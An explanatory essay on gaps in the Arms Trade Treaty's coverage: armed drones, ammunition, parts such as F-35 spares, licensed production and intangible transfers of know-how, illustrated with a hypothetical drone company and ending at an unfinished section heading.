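# Technology, Intangible Transfers and Dual-Use Goods Outside the Arms Trade Treaty

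## The Arms Trade Treaty and the terms used to describe what it covers

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is an international agreement that sets common standards for the cross-border trade in conventional arms, which are weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions, and it came into force on 24 December 2014. *Arms Trade Treaty*, a 2014 note by Peter Woolcott, the Australian ambassador who presided over the final negotiating conference, calls it the first legally binding instrument negotiated in the UN to set such standards. International law had long restricted transfers of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but only voluntary guidelines, regional codes and a UN reporting register covered conventional arms such as tanks, rifles and warships.

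Article 1 gives the treaty two objects: to establish the highest possible common standards for regulating the arms trade, and to end illicit trade and prevent diversion, which is the leakage of lawfully sold arms to buyers or uses that no government approved. Both serve the broader aims of peace and security, less human suffering, and more openness between states about what they sell. The treaty does not aim to stop the arms trade. Its preamble, in the official text printed as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), recognises that states have legitimate political, security, economic and commercial interests in it. The treaty also does not cover the production or possession of firearms inside a single country.

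The treaty had 118 parties on 24 August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference of the parties. Another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, so its licensing duties do not bind them. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page lists 52 more that have not joined. Membership varies by region. The ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12* (2026) puts the share of states that are parties at 23 per cent in Asia and 47 per cent in Oceania. The treaty is universal in the sense that it is open to all states and meant for all of them, as its preamble stresses the desirability of universal adherence.

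Three of the world's ten largest suppliers of major arms in 2021–25 are not parties to the treaty. They are the United States, with 42 per cent of world exports, Russia, with 6.8 per cent, and Israel, with 4.4 per cent, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). Together they supplied more than half of the total. The other seven (France, Germany, China, Italy, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Spain) are parties. The United States signed the treaty but told the UN in July 2019 that it does not intend to become a party. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia never signed, and in October 2026 one of its diplomats told a General Assembly committee that it has no plans to join because the treaty's standards fall well below Russia's own, as the state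 outlet RT reported in *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026).

*Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026), a briefing by the head of the treaty's secretariat, reports that 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters are parties to the treaty. Those 33 account for only about 43 per cent of the trade. The five largest buyers of 2021–25 (Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan) are also outside the treaty, but a buyer's absence matters less because the seller's government must assess the export whoever the buyer is.

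### What Articles 6 and 7 require

Each party to the treaty runs its own licensing system, and no international office approves arms sales. A company that wants to export applies to its government, and officials check whether the item needs a licence. If it does, they judge the proposed sale against the treaty's criteria and grant or refuse permission. The ATT Secretariat's *Arms Trade Treaty*, a chapter on how the system works, describes individual licences, which cover a set quantity for one named recipient, and less strict open and general licences, which let a firm ship unspecified quantities to recipients whom the government considers low-risk. The treaty also leaves enforcement to national law.

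Article 6 contains the prohibitions. A party must refuse a transfer that would break a binding Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo, or violate its relevant obligations under other international agreements. The meaning of "relevant" is open to argument. Guidance by the campaign coalition Control Arms (2026) suggests that it may include treaties on corruption, organised crime and human rights as well as those on arms. A party must also refuse if it knows, when it decides on the licence, that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. It cannot weigh that knowledge against the commercial or strategic benefits of the sale.

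Article 7 requires officials to assess exports that Article 6 does not forbid. They must assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or human rights law, or an offence under the treaties on terrorism and transnational organised crime to which the exporting state belongs. They must also take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence or serious violence against women and children. Officials then consider whether any measure, such as a programme agreed with the importing government, could reduce the danger. If an "overriding risk" of one of the listed harms remains, the exporting state must refuse the export.

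The treaty does not define "overriding", which leaves each party considerable room to interpret it. Woolcott describes the assessment as a complex balancing of considerations, and two licensing offices acting in good faith could reach different conclusions on the same application. The parties have endorsed the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), which describes how they approach the two articles, but it is not binding. If troubling information arrives after a licence has been granted, Article 7 only encourages the exporting state to reassess it.

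Suppose an air force with a record of bombing markets wants to buy missiles. If the seller's government knows that the missiles will be used to bomb another market, Article 6 prohibits the sale. If it knows about the record but not about any future plans, Article 7 requires it to assess how likely the air force is to bomb markets again, whether any safeguard would reduce that risk, and whether the remaining risk is overriding. The government may still approve the sale, but only after making this assessment.

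Both articles apply only to the arms, ammunition and parts that the treaty covers. They do not require a party to refuse or assess a sale of anything else. A Security Council embargo can still restrict such a sale, since it binds UN members independently of the treaty, and a government may require licences for far more than the treaty demands. Without a common obligation under the treaty, whether anyone assesses the sale depends on the exporting state's own rules or on other agreements it has joined.

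### The vocabulary of export control

The *item scope* of a treaty is the set of things whose transfer it regulates. This is separate from the activities it regulates, which in the Arms Trade Treaty are export, import, transit, trans-shipment (moving cargo from one carrier to another on the way) and brokering. If a by-law bans riding motorcycles in a park, whether it also covers electric scooters is a question about the item, not the activity of riding. The parties are still discussing item scope, and their August 2026 conference asked a sub-working group to continue its discussions on scope and national control lists.

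A *national control list* lists the items for which a state requires an export licence. The treaty requires every party to keep one and sets a minimum for its contents. The ATT Secretariat notes that states wanting to go further are often referred to the Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List, which has 22 main entries on items designed for military use.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a *supplier regime*, a group of exporting states that coordinates national export controls without a binding treaty. Its members, about forty states, share a policy and two control lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Each state applies the controls to its own exports, and no court enforces the agreement.

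*Technology* is a more confusing term because in ordinary speech it means devices, while in export control it means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This includes technical data, such as drawings, formulas and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and advice. In baking, for example, the recipe and a baker's lessons to an apprentice would be technology, but the oven would not. The treaty's preamble states that arms regulation should not hamper legitimate trade in equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, but the treaty does not define technology.

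*Software* means programs that a machine runs, like the one that controls when a bread maker kneads and bakes. Control lists usually treat it separately from technology. A buyer can run a program without understanding it, but technology such as a technical drawing helps only people who can read it and have a workshop.

An *intangible transfer* is a transfer of software or technology without a physical shipment, for example by email, download, remote access to a computer, or teaching. Reading a recipe to a cousin abroad over the telephone, instead of posting the recipe card, is an intangible transfer.

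A *dual-use item* is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, some agricultural fertilisers can also be used to make bombs, and an ordinary pickup truck can carry a machine gun.

"Dual-use" and "intangible" are easily confused because both terms come up in discussions of what arms treaties miss. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, while intangible transfers involve no physical shipment. A pickup truck is dual-use but tangible. Drawings of a missile warhead sent by email are intangible but have almost no civilian use. Autopilot software for hobby aircraft, downloaded from a website, is both, and a tank shipped by sea is neither. Closing these gaps requires different rules, since controls on email would not cover trucks and a longer list of goods would not cover transfers by email.

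### One drone, five sales

George and colleagues record that the Sudanese armed forces, at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since 2023, received major arms, including armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft, from Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of these five suppliers is a party to the treaty, so none had to apply Article 6 or Article 7, even to a complete aircraft. This is a gap in the treaty's membership. A gap in the items it covers is harder to see, because it can occur even in a state that has joined the treaty and fully complies with it.

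A hypothetical company in a state party to the Arms Trade Treaty makes an armed drone, and a foreign defence ministry wants the capability the drone provides. The company can sell that capability in any of five forms.

| Form of sale | What the buyer gets | How it travels | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished drone | An aircraft ready to fly and fire | Freight | None to speak of |
| Kit | All the parts of the same drone, for the buyer to assemble | Freight | None as a set |
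| Factory licence with training | Permission to build the drone, plus manuals and instructors | Documents and teaching | Little |
| Design file with software | Drawings of the drone and the programs that fly and aim it | Email | Little |
| Motors and chips | Ordinary commercial parts, of the sort that also go into crop-sprayers and camera drones | Freight | Extensive |

The third form is an example of licensed production, in which a company or government in one country permits manufacture in another and usually provides know-how as well. It may be worth more to the buyer than the first form, a shipment of ten drones, because a working factory can go on producing for years. The motors and chips help the buyer least, since the buyer must already know how to turn them into a weapon. They are also the only items in the table that thousands of civilian customers order every week.

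The five sales are otherwise identical. The buyer is the same ministry, and the licensing office holds the same reports that the ministry's air force has attacked civilians. Each sale could eventually give that air force armed drones. Which of the sales does the treaty require the company's government to check against Articles 6 and 7 before allowing them?

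## The arms and parts the treaty covers

The treaty obliges the company's government to assess the first two of the five drone sales, the finished aircraft and the kit. The aircraft falls under Article 2, which lists the arms the treaty covers. The kit falls under Article 4, which deals with parts, and the government has fewer duties over it. The same articles also govern ammunition, spare parts and newer kinds of weapon, but the text is much less clear about these.

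Article 2(1), as printed in the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), applies the treaty to all conventional arms in eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery of large calibre, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. *Article 2* (2021), a chapter in a legal commentary on the treaty, notes that the provision defines none of these categories. Articles 3 and 4, which cover munitions and parts, use the same list, so any doubt about whether an aircraft counts as a combat aircraft also applies to its bombs and wings.

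The list is closed, so a party may apply the treaty to other military equipment but does not have to. A draft of July 2012 included the words "at a minimum" here, but they caused confusion and controversy and the negotiators dropped them, according to *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), a law-journal article. Article 2(3) exempts a state that moves its own arms for its own use, for example to supply its troops abroad. The 2015 article argues that this exemption does not cover lending arms to an ally, because the arms must be for the state's own use.

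### A minimum fixed in 2014

Each party writes its own definitions of the eight categories, but Article 5(3) sets a minimum. For the first seven, the definitions must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms described when the treaty came into force on 24 December 2014. The Register is a voluntary system, begun in 1991, through which governments report their imports and exports of major weapons to the UN. For small arms and light weapons, the minimum comes from "relevant United Nations instruments" as they stood on the same date. Holtom (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, identifies these as the UN Firearms Protocol of 2001 and the International Tracing Instrument of 2005, which helps states trace illicit weapons.

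The Register was meant to publicise transfers of the kind of heavy weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War, in the hope of preventing secret build-ups. Its thresholds suit that purpose. It covers artillery from a calibre of 75 millimetres, warships from 500 tonnes, and smaller vessels that carry missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres.

Much military equipment falls below or outside these thresholds. In 2010 an expert who had sat on several of the Register's review groups listed what an arms trade treaty would need to add. The list, which Holtom reproduces, includes missiles with a range under 25 kilometres, tank transporters, bridge layers, some lightly armed fighting vehicles, refuelling aircraft, military transport aircraft, and many aircraft for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. It also includes small arms, ammunition and parts. The negotiators added these last three in some form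 and left the rest to each party's discretion. Article 5(3) encourages but does not require parties to apply the treaty to "the broadest range of conventional arms".

The Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List is much more detailed than the Register. The Register describes combat aircraft in a few lines, as fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets with weapons. The Munitions List's aircraft entry, ML10, covers military aircraft and drones whether or not they carry weapons, along with their engines, related equipment and components. The main test is whether the maker specially designed or modified the item for military use. A refuelling aircraft built for an air force and a fighter's landing gear both pass that test, but neither fits the Register's description of combat aircraft. The Munitions List also has entries for software and technology, which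 the Register lacks.

The two lists also change at different speeds. A group of government experts reviews the Register every three years, and its recommendations take effect only after the General Assembly endorses them. Technical experts from the Wassenaar states review the Munitions List more often, and the Arrangement announces the changes at its yearly plenary.

The Register changed little before 2014. In 2003 and 2006 the General Assembly lowered the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 millimetres and the warship threshold from 750 to 500 tonnes, and added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Holtom suggests that this record made the Register look like a stable base for a treaty. It also meant that the treaty's minimum was already eight years old when the treaty took effect.

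### Armed drones

The treaty does not mention drones. The chair's discussion paper at the start of the July 2012 negotiating conference listed 11 categories of arms and stated that they could be "manned or unmanned", but the final text omits that phrase. Whether the treaty covers an armed drone therefore depends on what the Register's fourth category, combat aircraft, included on 24 December 2014.

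The Register's 2006 expert group had already taken the view that the category covered armed drones, and the 2013 group repeated it. The 2013 group did not change the category's heading or description, but it asked states to report armed drones in line with draft descriptions it had written for both combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The UN's disarmament office then added subcategories for unmanned aircraft to the Register's online form, and the treaty's reporting form uses the same ones.

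In 2016 the next expert group changed the heading to "combat aircraft and unmanned aerial combat vehicles" and revised the description to match. The treaty still has only "combat aircraft", because later changes to the Register do not affect a minimum fixed in 2014. Before the treaty came into force, two expert groups had found that this category already included drones. A government could therefore make only a weak argument that the 2016 addition shows they were not covered before. Holtom also concludes that the treaty should cover armed drones.

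Drones built like helicopters took longer to settle. The 2016 group left the attack helicopter category to its successor. The 2019 group also deferred the question, but concluded that states should report any remotely piloted or unmanned weapon that has the characteristics of an existing category. In 2022 the experts recommended by consensus that the helicopter category include rotary-wing armed drones, according to the United Nations (2022) record of a General Assembly committee meeting. The Assembly endorsed the group's recommendations in a United Nations resolution on the Register.

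The most recent group, whose report came out in 2025, produced no concrete results. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) summarises an account of the discussions that the group's British member gave to the treaty's parties in March 2026. The experts reaffirmed that the Register covers both crewed and uncrewed systems that meet its descriptions. They identified warships as a priority, because small and uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities fall outside the current thresholds. They remained divided over ground-to-air missiles and over whether to add supporting equipment, such as refuelling and mine-laying platforms. Some governments do not want a wider Register. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the General Assembly's eightieth session said that it was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register and complained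 that others had used it in the past for purposes outside its scope.

The first of the five drone sales is therefore covered, at least if the drone has fixed wings. The company's government must check the sale against Article 6 and then Article 7. It should probably do the same if the drone is built like a helicopter, given the 2013 group's advice on reporting, but the case is weaker because the Register did not list such drones until 2022. An unarmed drone designed only for surveillance is generally outside the minimum.

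### Fewer duties for ammunition and parts

Article 3 covers ammunition and munitions "fired, launched or delivered by" the listed arms, such as rifle cartridges, artillery shells and bombs dropped by combat aircraft. Article 4 covers parts and components, but only when the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the listed arms. Both articles require a party to control these exports and to apply Articles 6 and 7 before authorising them. Several other articles mention only the arms listed in Article 2(1).

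| Duty | Arms | Ammunition | Parts within Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control exports (Articles 3 to 5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse prohibited transfers (Article 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess exports for risk (Article 7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to regulate imports where necessary (Article 8) | Yes | No | No |
| Regulate transit where necessary and feasible (Article 9) | Yes | No | No |
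| Regulate brokering (Article 10) | Yes | No | No |
| Take measures against diversion (Article 11) | Yes | No | No |
| Keep export records (Article 12) | Yes | No | No |
| Report exports and imports each year (Article 13) | Yes | No | No |

A Ghanaian diplomat quoted in the 2015 article compared the treatment of ammunition to including the football player but not the ball. The article suggests that the missing duties on brokering and transit may not matter, because the weapons that fire the ammunition remain fully covered. That is a fair point about an army buying its first rifles, but it is less convincing for an army that already has rifles and needs only cartridges, or an air force that has jets and needs only parts to keep them flying. A dealer based in a state party could arrange for shells to go from one foreign country to another, and Article 10 would not require the dealer's government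 to regulate the deal.

Article 6 narrows this gap a little. It forbids a party to authorise "any transfer" of ammunition or parts that would break its prohibitions, and the treaty's definition of a transfer includes transit and brokering. But a government that does not require permission for the transit of shells has no authorisation to refuse.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted at the March 2026 meeting that Article 11, on diversion, does not explicitly cover ammunition. It said that a newer UN framework on managing ammunition from production to disposal could help. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation records that experts are still working on voluntary guidance under that framework for securing ammunition supply chains.

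If the company exports ten finished drones, its government must record the sale and include it in the annual report. If it exports the same drones as kits, the government must still assess the export but does not have to record or report it. Anyone following the regional arms balance through those reports could therefore miss the kits.

### Kits, fighter-jet spares and a guidance chip

Whether Article 4 covers parts depends on the form in which they are exported. *Article 4* (2021), another chapter of the legal commentary, explains that the aim is to stop exporters from getting round export controls by breaking even a complex weapon down into a small number of parts. According to Holtom, states generally understood the article this way during the negotiations. On this narrow reading, the article covers kits and very little else.

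The wider reading covers any part specially designed for military use. It follows the practice of states that already control such parts because they base their control lists on the Munitions List or the EU's Common Military List. Kirkham (2026) takes a similarly broad view in *Parts and Components*, a statement for Control Arms, describing parts as the elements that make up the listed arms and pointing out that buyers use them both to build new weapons and to keep old ones working.

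The treaty also covers the second of the five sales, the full drone kit, on either reading. The narrow reading is harder to apply if the company leaves something out. Suppose it ships everything except the propellers, which the buyer can get from a hobby shop. The shipment is not literally a complete drone, but it still gives this buyer the capability to assemble one. The same is true if the company sends the wings in March and the engines in June. Since the purpose of Article 4 is to prevent evasion, a licensing office should look at the whole order and at what the buyer already has.

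Spares for the F-35, a fighter jet whose parts come from companies in several countries, are a more difficult case. Kirkham reports that governments in the programme often authorise exports of parts under bulk licences, which allow very large quantities to be exported over many years. In some treaty parties, the parts move outside the usual licensing procedures or without any licence. During Israel's bombardment of Gaza, several treaty parties in the programme suspended or stopped direct transfers of weapon systems to Israel because of the risk of serious violations of international law, but some of them kept supplying parts that reached Israel indirectly through the programme.

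On the narrow reading, most of these exports fall outside Article 4. Replacement fuel pumps are not enough to assemble an F-35, and neither are tail sections. Each government can correctly say that its own exports do not give anyone the capability to build the jet, although together the suppliers provide everything needed to build the jets and keep them flying. The case for covering parts sent to a factory that assembles new aircraft is stronger than the case for covering spares, because those parts are meant for assembly and the participating governments have planned the production jointly.

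On the wider reading, parts designed for the F-35 are covered, and each government must apply Articles 6 and 7 before it authorises their export. But if a government assesses the risk once and then issues a licence for many years, the buyer may start a war during that time, and Article 7(7) only encourages the government to reassess the risk. Kirkham argues that the treaty requires a separate assessment of every transfer. The text does not say this explicitly, but Article 7(5) requires authorisations to be "detailed", which is hard to reconcile with a licence that sets no clear limit on quantities or recipients. At the March 2026 meeting, Control Arms argued that open-ended licences are also inconsistent with Article 7(7), but no other delegation responded.

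Exporting a single guidance chip does not give anyone the capability to assemble a missile, so on the narrow reading the chip is outside Article 4. On the wider reading, the chip is covered only if the manufacturer designed it specially for a missile's guidance system. An ordinary commercial chip is not covered, even if it would steer the missile just as well.

The wording favours the narrow reading, because the phrase about form and capability would add nothing if Article 4 covered every part designed for military use. But the treaty gives no guidance on how to apply the phrase, and a legal commentary that Holtom quotes concludes that parties may have broad discretion. The commentary suggested that the parties explore the article at their conferences. By 2021 they had not done so, and in 2026 the working group still listed the handling of parts as an open problem.

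A government whose own law controls F-35 spares must follow that law on either reading of the treaty. The wider reading adds a duty to the treaty's other parties to assess those exports, and exempting the spares would break the treaty only on that reading.

### What governments control in practice

Each party must give the treaty's secretariat the control list it keeps under Article 5(2), and Article 5(4) encourages it to publish the list. New parties must also send the secretariat an initial report on their laws and control lists. These reports are the main evidence of what governments control.

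By February 2021, 80 parties had submitted initial reports, and 63 of the reports were public. Holtom found that 53 of the parties with public reports declared a national control list. All 53 lists covered ammunition, 52 covered parts, and 51 covered all eight categories of arms. Many parties had borrowed from existing lists. Sixteen cited the EU list, seven cited the Munitions List, and ten cited both. Holtom estimates that at least 38 parties rely on one or the other. These are the 27 EU members, which align their lists with the EU's, and 11 other parties that take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

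The difference between the two readings of Article 4 matters less in practice for these states, because their own lists already cover more than kits. Some of them are among the world's largest arms exporters. But their lists do not guarantee a careful assessment, as the F-35 licences show.

Coverage is thinner among the other parties. Kirkham counted 53 parties that had reported controlling parts by 2025, most of them in the EU, the Wassenaar Arrangement or both. That is one more than Holtom found in the public reports four years earlier. The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, so fewer than half have reported controlling parts.

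The remaining states parties may still control parts. Some have not submitted an initial report, and others have kept theirs confidential. A state can also have controls without a control list. Five of the ten states that told the secretariat they had no list (El Salvador, Jamaica, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) still submitted an annual report in 2020.

A state may also declare a list that falls short of the treaty's minimum. Holtom noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically checked the lists against Article 5(3).

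Many parties were still working on their lists in 2026. At the March meeting, El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo described their progress. All three had found it difficult to match their existing legal categories to those in Article 2(1), although their laws on firearms, ammunition and explosives gave them some basis for controls. Saferworld, an organisation that helps governments implement the treaty, said that existing laws often concentrate on small arms and that some states see themselves only as importers, overlooking their role in transit, brokering or new arms production. It recommends that they adopt an established international list instead of writing their own. New Zealand has drawn up a model list for Pacific island states.

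### Newer weapons

In *ATT Scope*, another statement for Control Arms, Linney (March 2026) complained that the treaty's list was already too limited and out of date when states adopted it. Linney argued that autonomous weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and some uncrewed systems may fall outside the treaty, depending on how each state interprets it.

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human operator. The treaty has no separate category for them, but some can still fall within its existing categories. A battle tank that no longer needs a crew, for example, still has the armour and gun of a battle tank. The Register's experts took this approach in 2019 when they asked states to report unmanned weapons that fit the existing descriptions. On that view, classification depends on the kind of weapon, regardless of whether a person or a computer controls it.

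The larger gap is for weapons that resemble nothing on the list. An uncrewed boat packed with explosives may weigh only a few tonnes, far below the Register's threshold for a warship. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation, told the March meeting that uncrewed maritime systems are currently outside the treaty's scope. Portable lasers also seem to be outside it. The description of small arms and light weapons that the Register's experts drafted in 2019 covers weapons that launch a projectile "by the action of an explosive", which a laser does not do.

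Linney also included mortars under 75 millimetres among the weapons that the treaty does not control, which appears to be a mistake. They are too small for the Register's artillery category, but they count as light weapons. The Tracing Instrument, one of the two documents that set the minimum for small arms and light weapons, lists mortars of less than 100 millimetres, and the experts' 2019 description includes those under 75 millimetres. Linney's point about explosives is sounder. Article 3 does not cover hand grenades or military explosives sold in bulk, because they do not need any of the listed arms to deliver them. It does cover bombs designed for combat aircraft, because the aircraft deliver them.

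At the March meeting, some delegations raised artificial intelligence and the blurring line between civilian and military technology. Others warned against paying too much attention to emerging technologies while many states still struggle to control small arms and parts. In the meeting's conclusions, the chair responded to those who had raised dual-use technology by recalling that the treaty applies to conventional arms.

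### How the list could change

The treaty has no procedure specifically for updating its list. Article 17(4) requires the conference of the parties to review how the treaty is working, "including developments in the field of conventional arms", and to consider questions of interpretation and proposed amendments. The conference can recommend, for example, that parties read "combat aircraft" to include every kind of armed drone, but a recommendation does not bind them.

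Holtom sets out three ways to bring the treaty into line with the Register. The conference could recommend that parties use the Register's latest descriptions. The parties could amend Article 2(1) whenever the Register changes. Or they could amend Article 5(3) once, removing its reference to the date of entry into force, so that the minimum would follow later changes to the Register.

The third option would save the most work, but it would make the treaty depend on decisions made elsewhere. The Register belongs to the whole UN, including Russia and the United States, which are not parties to the treaty. Its experts have struggled to agree on changes, and their latest review made none. One advantage of the fixed date is that the treaty's minimum would stay the same if states ever narrowed the Register. None of the three options would add the parts and supporting equipment that the Munitions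 List covers, so Holtom also suggests a working group that could recommend changes of its own.

A formal amendment must follow Article 20. Any party has been able to propose one since 24 December 2020, six years after the treaty came into force, but the conference can consider proposals only every three years. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least 180 days before the meeting. A majority of the parties, currently 60 of 118, must then say within 120 days that they support considering it.

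At the conference, the parties must first try to reach consensus on the amendment. If they fail, they can adopt it by a three-quarters majority of those voting for or against. The ATT Secretariat recorded 91 parties at the August 2026 conference, so an amendment would have needed 69 votes if all of them had voted. It would take effect 90 days after a majority of the parties had formally accepted it, and only for those that had done so. The rest could keep the old list indefinitely, so parties could have different duties over the same weapon.

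The parties are not yet close to this stage. In 2026 they discussed whether to set up an informal group of technical experts to review published control lists and make general recommendations. Supporters thought it would advance the technical work, while others worried about its mandate and the strain on a crowded programme. Control Arms described the proposal as unresolved. The August conference asked its working group to keep discussing whether such a group would be useful.

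## Production know-how and licensed manufacture

When the drone company sells a factory licence with training, the buyer gets permission to build the aircraft and the knowledge to do so, but no drones or parts. The treaty lists neither the permission nor the knowledge, so the company's government does not have to check the licence against Articles 6 and 7. In *Firing Blanks*, Alley also reads the treaty as not including agreements that permit another country to manufacture or reassemble the listed weapons. Parts that travel alongside the licence may still fall under Article 4, and drones that the factory later exports may fall under Article 2. The treaty's requirements over the life of the deal therefore depend on what crosses a border and from which state.

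### What the buyer learns

Drawings show the shape and materials of each part and how far its dimensions may vary, but they rarely show how to make it. For a drone's carbon-fibre wing, the factory also needs process data, such as the order in which to lay the sheets of fibre and the temperature at which the resin hardens. It needs tooling, including moulds for the wing and frames that hold the pieces in line while the glue sets. Quality-control procedures specify how much load a finished wing must bear and which flaws mean it must be scrapped. Training covers what the documents leave out. For example, an experienced technician can tap a wing and hear a hollow spot under the surface, a skill new technicians learn by working alongside experienced ones.

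Few licences transfer all the relevant know-how. *Transfer of Defense Technologies*, a study by Kozyulin that UNIDIR commissioned around 2012, describes the typical licence as covering production engineering, quality control and resource planning. It may or may not include design engineering or the methods for making critical materials. A factory without the design engineering can build the same drone for twenty years, but its engineers will struggle to adapt the wing for a heavier warhead because they do not know why the original designers chose that shape.

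### Licences, ventures, offsets and copies

Kozyulin sorts transfers of defence technology into five forms. In *licensed production*, the kind of deal the drone company made, the owner of the design usually collects royalties. The Small Arms Survey's *Multiplying the Sources* (2007) notes that owners also have other commercial reasons to grant licences, such as gaining market share. The term *technology transfer deal* loosely covers any sale of knowledge, from blueprints to courses, with or without the right to make a particular weapon. In a *joint venture*, the partners develop or build the weapon together. Often one partner provides the skill and the other provides the money and learns to do the work. In 1981, Brazil's aircraft maker Embraer agreed to design and build the AMX fighter with two Italian firms. Brazil's industrial development agency credits the project with much of the country's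 ability to manage and integrate complex aircraft programmes.

An *offset* is something extra that a seller gives to win an order, such as investment or subcontracts for local firms. It often includes know-how that the seller would have preferred to keep. Kozyulin considers offsets the most destabilising form of transfer because they are cheap. By his estimate, a buyer who wants only the technology pays about as much as 50 finished weapons would cost, while a buyer who gets it as an offset pays about 30 per cent on top of the order. He gives no data for these rules of thumb. If a fighter costs $40 million, the technology would cost $2 billion alone, or $480 million as an offset to an order for 40 fighters. On these figures, the offset is cheaper for orders of up to about 166 aircraft, and few air forces ever buy that many at once.

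Know-how acquired cheaply may be of poor quality. India has required offsets since 2005, worth at least 30 per cent of any contract above roughly $64 million. Indian experts whom Kozyulin cites say that the policy brought simulators, maintenance depots and ground-handling equipment, but that foreign firms kept their core manufacturing methods to themselves. In 1993 a government committee set a goal of raising the domestic share of India's defence equipment from 30 to 70 per cent by 2005, but the share was still 30 per cent when Kozyulin wrote.

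In *reverse engineering*, engineers take a weapon apart, measure it and work out how to make another, without needing the supplier's consent. According to Kozyulin, Iran learned this way to make about 15 per cent of the parts for the American fighters it had bought before its 1979 revolution, and it copied American anti-tank missiles. It also bought Russian licences for tanks and armoured vehicles, and got help with missiles from China and North Korea. Few arms industries have relied on only one of these methods.

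Export controls can do little to prevent copying except when the original weapon is exported. The treaty requires a party to assess that export, but its list of harms does not mention copying. The European Union's 1998 code on arms exports did list reverse engineering as a risk for governments to consider. Such an assessment would not have prevented the copying of weapons bought decades earlier or captured in war.

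### A licence deal, step by step

Suppose the drone company, whose government is a party to the treaty, agrees to set up a production line for the foreign ministry. The deal runs for several years, and different things cross the border at each step.

| Step | What crosses the border | What the treaty requires of the seller's government |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Permission to build the drone | Nothing |
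| Documents | Drawings, process data and test procedures | Nothing |
| Equipment | Machine tools, moulds and test rigs | Nothing |
| Training | Instructors going out or trainees coming in | Nothing |
| First batch | Complete kits for the factory to assemble | Assessment under Articles 6 and 7 |
| Later batches | Engines and guidance units that the factory cannot yet make | Assessment, if Article 4 covers them |
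| Full production | Nothing | Nothing |
| Export by the factory | Finished drones | Nothing, though the factory's own state must assess the export if it is a party |

The treaty does not cover production equipment, even though machine tools are physical goods. Many of them have civilian uses. A lathe that turns engine parts for a drone, for example, can also turn them for a tractor. But the treaty does not cover even the mould for an armed drone's wing, which has no other use, because a mould is neither a weapon nor a part of one.

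Article 4 covers the later batches only if exporting them provides the capability to assemble a listed weapon. A crate of engines would not normally do so. In a licence deal, however, the seller knows exactly which parts the factory makes itself, because the seller taught it to make them. If the factory lacks only the engines, supplying them allows it to complete the drone. The seller's government therefore has good reason to assess the engines even on the narrow reading of the article.

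Once the factory can make every part of the drone, the seller's government has no more exports to assess under the treaty. The treaty does not regulate production inside a state, and drones that go from the factory to the local air force do not cross a border. If the air force then uses them to bomb a market, the treaty will not have required any party to consider that risk since the last shipment of parts.

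In a commentary that SIPRI (2013) published with two days of negotiations left, Holtom called for a clause to stop governments from evading their obligations through assembly kits, licensed production and transfers of technology. Article 4 of the treaty covers the kits, but no provision covers licensed production or technology transfers.

Good faith governs how a state carries out the duties it has accepted, and it cannot easily add know-how to a closed list of arms. A lawyer might still argue that a party acts in bad faith if it refuses to sell drones to an abusive air force and then licenses a factory to build them. That argument has some force where the licence is plainly a substitute for the refused shipment. But most licence deals would not look like evasion, because the buyer wants a factory for its own reasons, such as jobs, prestige or protection against a supplier that might cut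 it off.

### Defence cooperation agreements

Large production deals often rest on an agreement between governments, and Article 26 covers the treaty's effect on such agreements. Its first paragraph, in the text printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, preserves parties' obligations under other international agreements, present or future, where those obligations are consistent with the treaty. The second paragraph bars citing the treaty as grounds for voiding a defence cooperation agreement between two parties.

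Suppose the seller's government has promised the buyer's government a drone factory and engines for ten years, and in the third year the buyer goes to war and starts bombing markets. The seller's government cannot use the treaty to void the agreement, but it can refuse the next shipment of engines if Article 4 covers them and Article 6 or 7 requires a refusal. The agreement remains in force, but Article 26 no longer protects the promise to deliver those engines because that promise is no longer consistent with the treaty.

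It is less clear what happens if the government has to refuse every shipment for years, leaving the agreement formally in force but unused. The better view is that even this does not void the agreement, because otherwise two parties could free themselves from Article 6 by signing a cooperation agreement first. The second paragraph also protects only agreements between parties, so it does not cover a deal with Saudi Arabia or India.

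Article 26 hardly matters for the drawings and the instructors, because the treaty imposes no duty concerning them and so cannot conflict with a promise to provide them.

### Iranian drones made in Russia

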